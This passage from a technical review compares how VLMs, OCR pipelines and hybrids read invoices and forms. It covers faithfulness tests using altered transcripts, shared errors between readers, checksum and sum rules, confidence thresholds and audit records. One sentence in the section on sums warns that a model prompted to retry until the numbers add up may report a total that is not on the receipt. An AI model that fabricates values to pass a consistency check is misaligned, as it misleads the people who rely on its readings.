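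Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A run that uses the crop and a run that ignores it earn the same reward if both answers are right, so training can't favour the first. They present this as a hypothesis, because testing it would require training matched models that differ only in their rewards.

FaithEyes comes close to such a comparison. Removing the scaling of the tool reward cut the share of correct answers with a helpful crop from 76.2 to 40.8 percent on HR-Bench 4K. This shows that the reward affects where a model crops, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the crops. FaithTwI provides some evidence against the hypothesis. Even the version trained without question selection and rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting recognised what a crop showed 91.9 percent of the time.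 Rewarding only the final answer may therefore be harmful mainly when nothing in the worked examples or training questions encourages the model to look at the image.

### Applying the test to OCR transcripts

For documents, the most important tool output is often an OCR transcript. Wang, Peng and colleagues propose replacing the returned text with text from another region or with an empty result, but they did not try this. Returning the correct transcript with one value changed suits documents better.

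| What the tool returns | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Text from another part of the page | Whether the answer depends on having the relevant text |
| An empty result | Whether the agent reports the failure, returns to the image or guesses |
| The right text with "$1,250" changed to "$6,250" | Whether the answer depends on that value |

Suppose the agent has both the page image and the altered transcript, and must decide whether the invoice is below a $5,000 limit. If it answers "above the limit", it followed the transcript. If it answers "below the limit", it relied on either the image or a language prior, and we would have to edit the image too to find out which. The best response is to report that the page and the transcript disagree.

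The VEG formula also works for transcripts, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the real transcript. Suppose the confidence gap is 0.90 with the real transcript. If replacing it with text from another region lowers the gap to 0.30, the VEG is 0.60. A transcript with an altered amount supports a wrong answer and might lower the gap to −0.80, which gives a VEG of 1.70. Testers should therefore compare agents only on the same kind of replacement.

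A high VEG isn't always desirable for a transcript because, unlike a crop of the page's own pixels, a transcript is another system's reading of them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* shows that VLM-based OCR can silently replace unusual words. An agent that relies completely on such a transcript will repeat the error, so its answer will be faithful to the tool output but not to the page.

Whether the transcript depends on the page and whether the answer depends on the transcript need separate tests. For the first, Karamolegkou and colleagues measure "image gain", which estimates, token by token, how much an OCR model's output depends on the image. Replacing the transcript tests the second. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if the OCR model guesses an account number and the agent copies it exactly, the answer depends completely on the transcript but hardly at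 all on the page.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how models handle such conflicts. They tested models with false screen descriptions, and the models often followed the descriptions instead of the image. Those descriptions came with the screenshot, not from a tool the model had called. A model might rely on a transcript more because it called the tool, or less if it had already read the amount itself.

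## Checking a reading before it is used

Tests that replace crops or edit images show how a model behaves in general, but not whether it has read a particular invoice correctly. Before paying, a company can compare the reading with a second reading or with other numbers on the page, check the model's confidence, or have a person look at the scan.

### Two readers and the mistakes they share

In double reading, two systems read the same field, and a person checks it if they differ. An error goes undetected only when both readers give the same wrong value:

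P(undetected) = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong value | both wrong)

Suppose two readers each misread 2 percent of 10,000 fields, or 200 fields. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of fields, or four. If instead half of each reader's mistakes are also made by the other, both give the same wrong value on 100 fields.

| How the mistakes are related | Fields sent to a person | Undetected errors |
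|---|---|---|
| Independent and always different | 396 | 0 |
| Independent, same value half the time | 394 | 2 |
| Half of all mistakes shared | About 200 | 100 |

With shared mistakes, double reading removes only half of the errors. The readers also disagree less often, so a company that judged them by their agreement would prefer this pair. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating errors from agreement typically assume independence and fail when models share errors. If the readers disagreed on 2 percent of fields, such a method would estimate that about one in 10,000 fields has an undetected error, instead of one in 100. Checking a random sample of the fields on which the readers agree is more reliable. If 300 such fields contain no errors, the true error rate among agreed fields is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

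A second reading by the same model is not very independent of the first. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) had a small VLM read screens from simulated phone apps. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9 percent of the time. The apps draw repeated screens identically, but a company that submits the same scan twice is also giving the model identical images.

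Studies of invoices and forms also find that repeating a reading is a weak way to check it. They measure the check by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each reading by how often five attempts agreed and obtained an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, obtained 0.74 with five attempts by GPT-4o.

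Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. These rates may not carry over to reading, because an amount can be misread in many more than three ways. But leading models did sometimes agree on the same wrong reading of Cheng and colleagues' misspelt signs.

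Agreement between models can still be more useful than a judge model. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, compared transcripts from different VLMs, on the principle that correct readings agree while wrong ones tend to differ from each other. On 1,000 PDF pages scored by people, comparing a transcript with one from Qwen2-VL-7B identified its quality with an F1 of 51.3, compared with 36.1 when the same model was used as a judge. Neither score is high enough for approving payments. One differing digit also barely affects a comparison of whole pages, so amounts need to be compared separately.

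The second reader also shouldn't see the first reading. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, had VLMs read single letters that students wrote as exam answers. Adding the expected letters to the prompt reduced the number of correct answers that GPT-5.2 marked wrong from 144 to 27, but raised the number of wrong answers it accepted from 5 to 80. Asking a second model "Is the total $1,750?" risks the same bias.

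### Conventional OCR as the second reader

Conventional OCR is a promising second check on a VLM's reading because it often makes different kinds of mistakes. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs sometimes repeated text endlessly or switched to another script, which the conventional systems did not do. The advantage shrinks if the "OCR" system contains a language model, as many newer ones do.

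The simplest comparison is to search for the VLM's value in the OCR transcript. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) reject any value that does not appear there word for word. This catches invented payment terms, but not a subtotal reported as the total, because the subtotal is also on the page. It also rejects a correct reading if the transcript is wrong, and it can't check whether a box is ticked.

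In Kumar's test, signals from OCR alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.880 for signals from the VLM's token probabilities. The test had only 267 fields, so this difference could be due to chance. Combining these signals with a second, differently structured reading raised the AUROC to 0.928.

### OCR pipelines, VLMs and hybrids on the same documents

The best system for the first reading depends on the document. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription and question answering separately. On handwriting, commercial OCR services had a character error rate of 9.9 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for VLMs with a task-specific prompt. On medical prescriptions, both had error rates above 65 percent. The next table shows how often responses to questions contained the right answer.

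| Documents | OCR, then a language model | VLM transcript, then a language model | VLM directly from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-page forms and letters | 84.1% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 73.5% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Multi-page documents | 51.7% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

Answering directly from the image worked best when layout mattered, probably because a plain transcript loses the layout. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that OCR is more reliable for long documents, but a two-point lead is weak evidence with fewer than 500 samples per dataset. The VLMs were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the methods may rank differently with stronger models.

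*OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid that receives both the image and the OCR text, which DISCO did not test. It used two collections of business documents from the software company SAP, and SAP's own OCR engine. The table shows the average F1 for four of the models, all of which are now old.

| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
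| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

OCR text helped the models that read images poorly and made little difference to the others. But a hybrid's answer can't be independently checked against the OCR transcript, because the model has seen the transcript and may have copied an error from it. F1 doesn't measure this drawback.

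### Sums, formats and check digits

Arithmetic can check some readings without a second reader. On an invoice, the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. If a model misreads a subtotal of $1,250 as $1,750 but reads the line items correctly, the sum won't match. In tables with totals at several levels, a mismatch can also show where the error is. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses such totals in budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka to trace failures to particular pages and rows. The amount on a bank cheque can be checked in a similar way because it appears in both words and digits. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (Halder, Tong and Wu, 2025) describes banks comparing the two to detect fraud.

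A failed sum doesn't prove that the model misread the document. Hemmer and colleagues relabelled two sets of receipts by hand, and 3.5 and 4.5 percent of the documents still broke the study's rules. The most common cause was confusion between commas and decimal points. Other causes were discounts that the rules didn't cover, unreadable values and mistakes in the shop's own arithmetic. A document that fails a check should therefore go to a person. If software instead prompts the model to try again until the numbers add up, the model may report a total that isn't on the receipt.

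A correct sum doesn't prove that the model read each figure correctly either. If a model swaps a subtotal of $1,250 and a tax of $250, they still add up to $1,500. Hemmer and colleagues allow a difference of 0.5 percent for rounding, so $1,255 would pass in place of $1,250. They also skip a rule when one of its values is missing. *MADP* (2026), which describes an invoice system in use, raises confidence to "near certainty" when such checks pass. That confidence seems too high, especially as a correct sum doesn't verify the payee or the date.

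Check digits are stricter. To test an international bank account number (IBAN), software moves the first four characters to the end, converts letters to numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Misreading one digit changes the number by

d × 10^k, with d between 1 and 9

and swapping two different neighbouring digits a and b changes it by

9(a − b) × 10^k

Since 97 is a prime number that divides neither, the check catches every error of these two kinds. An unrelated string of digits would pass about one time in 97, and a valid IBAN copied from the wrong part of the page would always pass.

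How much rules help depends on the documents. Jin and colleagues found that rules added little on invoices and advertising orders. These documents contained no identifiers with check digits, and the wrong values were usually in a valid format. In one case, the model gave the date of printing instead of the date of issue.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold lets a company accept readings with high scores and send the rest to a person. The score can be based on the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If the model writes 1250 as four tokens with probabilities 0.999, 0.62, 0.99 and 0.999, the lowest probability shows that the 2 is doubtful, while the first token's probability and the average of 0.90 are both much higher.

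Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, fine-tuned a model with three billion parameters on about 130,000 pages from Bangladeshi land registers, where one wrong digit can attach land to the wrong record. They found that the lowest token probability worked well as a check on individual fields, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. On the registers' index pages, the first token's probability performed close to chance.

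A threshold of 0.99 for every field passed 2,702 index pages (53 percent), and all but 19 of those (99.3 percent) were completely correct. But in five of the 15 test villages, accuracy among passed pages was below 99 percent, so Munim and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and an audit for each new village.

Token probabilities were much less useful in Kumar's study of invoices, with an AUROC of 0.705, than on the land records. A likely reason is that Munim and colleagues had trained their model on the same kind of register, and that a language prior can't make a wrong plot number look probable. On an invoice, a model can be confident in a plausible value that belongs to another field. Averaging over tokens doesn't explain the gap, because the average also worked well on the land records.

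Asking a model to state its confidence is no better. In Jin and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. They combined it with image sharpness, a comparison with OCR, the value's position on similar documents, format rules and a second VLM. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.92 on real invoices and 0.997 on synthetic ones. On real invoices, it accepted 28 percent of fields when the target was at most 5 percent errors among accepted fields, and 49 percent when the target was 10 percent. Either error rate is too high for payments without further checks. The study also ignores the order of day and month when comparing dates, so reading 4 March as 3 April would count as correct.

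Confidence scores that work on one kind of document can fail on another. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to estimate separately whether a value is right and whether the region cited for it is right. With the fine-tuned model, the AUROC for values was 0.940 on familiar kinds of document but 0.611 on an unfamiliar form. Labelling about 120 fields from each of two new datasets raised the AUROC for regions from 0.641 to 0.905 on one and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. Reliability can also vary by language. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026), one common confidence score was less reliable in Chinese than in English for four of five models.

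If the score is a well-calibrated probability p that the reading is right, human review is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > C

where d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, L is the loss from an error and C is the cost of a check. If a wrong total costs $500, a check costs $1 and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, the company should review every total with a confidence below 99.75 percent.

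### Human review of selected fields

Munim and colleagues timed four operators, who worked about three times faster when they corrected drafts than when they typed records from scratch. Every content field was right on 59 of 60 corrected index pages, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones. For full records, which include long passages about the owners, every content field was right on 37 of 60 corrected records and 14 of 60 typed ones. The study was small and didn't measure whether reviewers start approving drafts without checking them, a habit known as automation bias.

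That habit could matter more than the choice of threshold. Suppose 200 of 10,000 fields are wrong, and the threshold sends 194 of the wrong ones to reviewers, who miss one error in ten. About 19 errors survive review and six bypass it, leaving about 25. A perfect threshold would send all 200 to review and still leave about 20.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes measuring how often reviewers accept machine errors and how often they change correct readings. The paper is theoretical and reports no such measurements. A company could make them by adding known errors to the review queue, then removing those errors before the data are used.

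People affected by an error can also help find it, but only some have a reason to report it. Grabowski's system emails students their results and asks them to respond if their grade should be higher. Of 61 exams, it would have graded three too low and four too high. Students whose grades are too high have little reason to complain, and the same is true of a supplier who receives $1,750 instead of $1,250.

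### A record that lets someone find the error later

Some errors will pass every check, so a system should keep enough information for a person to trace them. Harikrishnan and colleagues point out that an auditor can't check a value without knowing where it came from. Munim and colleagues log both the model's draft and the reviewer's final version. A full record for the invoice total might look like this.

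| What to record | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | The original scan, with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes | Shows whether the scan itself was unclear or wrong |
| Image given to the model | The reduced page or the crop | Shows whether resizing removed the detail |
| Region | Page 1, with a box around the "Total" line | Takes the reviewer straight to the evidence |
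| Raw reading | "$1,750", with the model version, prompt and confidence | Preserves the error exactly as the model made it |
| Checks | OCR read "$1,250"; the line items add up to $1,250 | Explains why the system accepted or questioned the value |
| Corrected value | 1250.00, with the reviewer's name, the time and the reason | Separates the model's reading from the human decision |

The corrected value should never overwrite the raw reading. If a reviewer later finds that one model version often reads 2 as 7, the company can search for other amounts that version read and check them against the scans. Reviewers can also use a log of raw readings to find errors that look normal on a single document, such as the date that Patel and colleagues' model repeated on every cheque.
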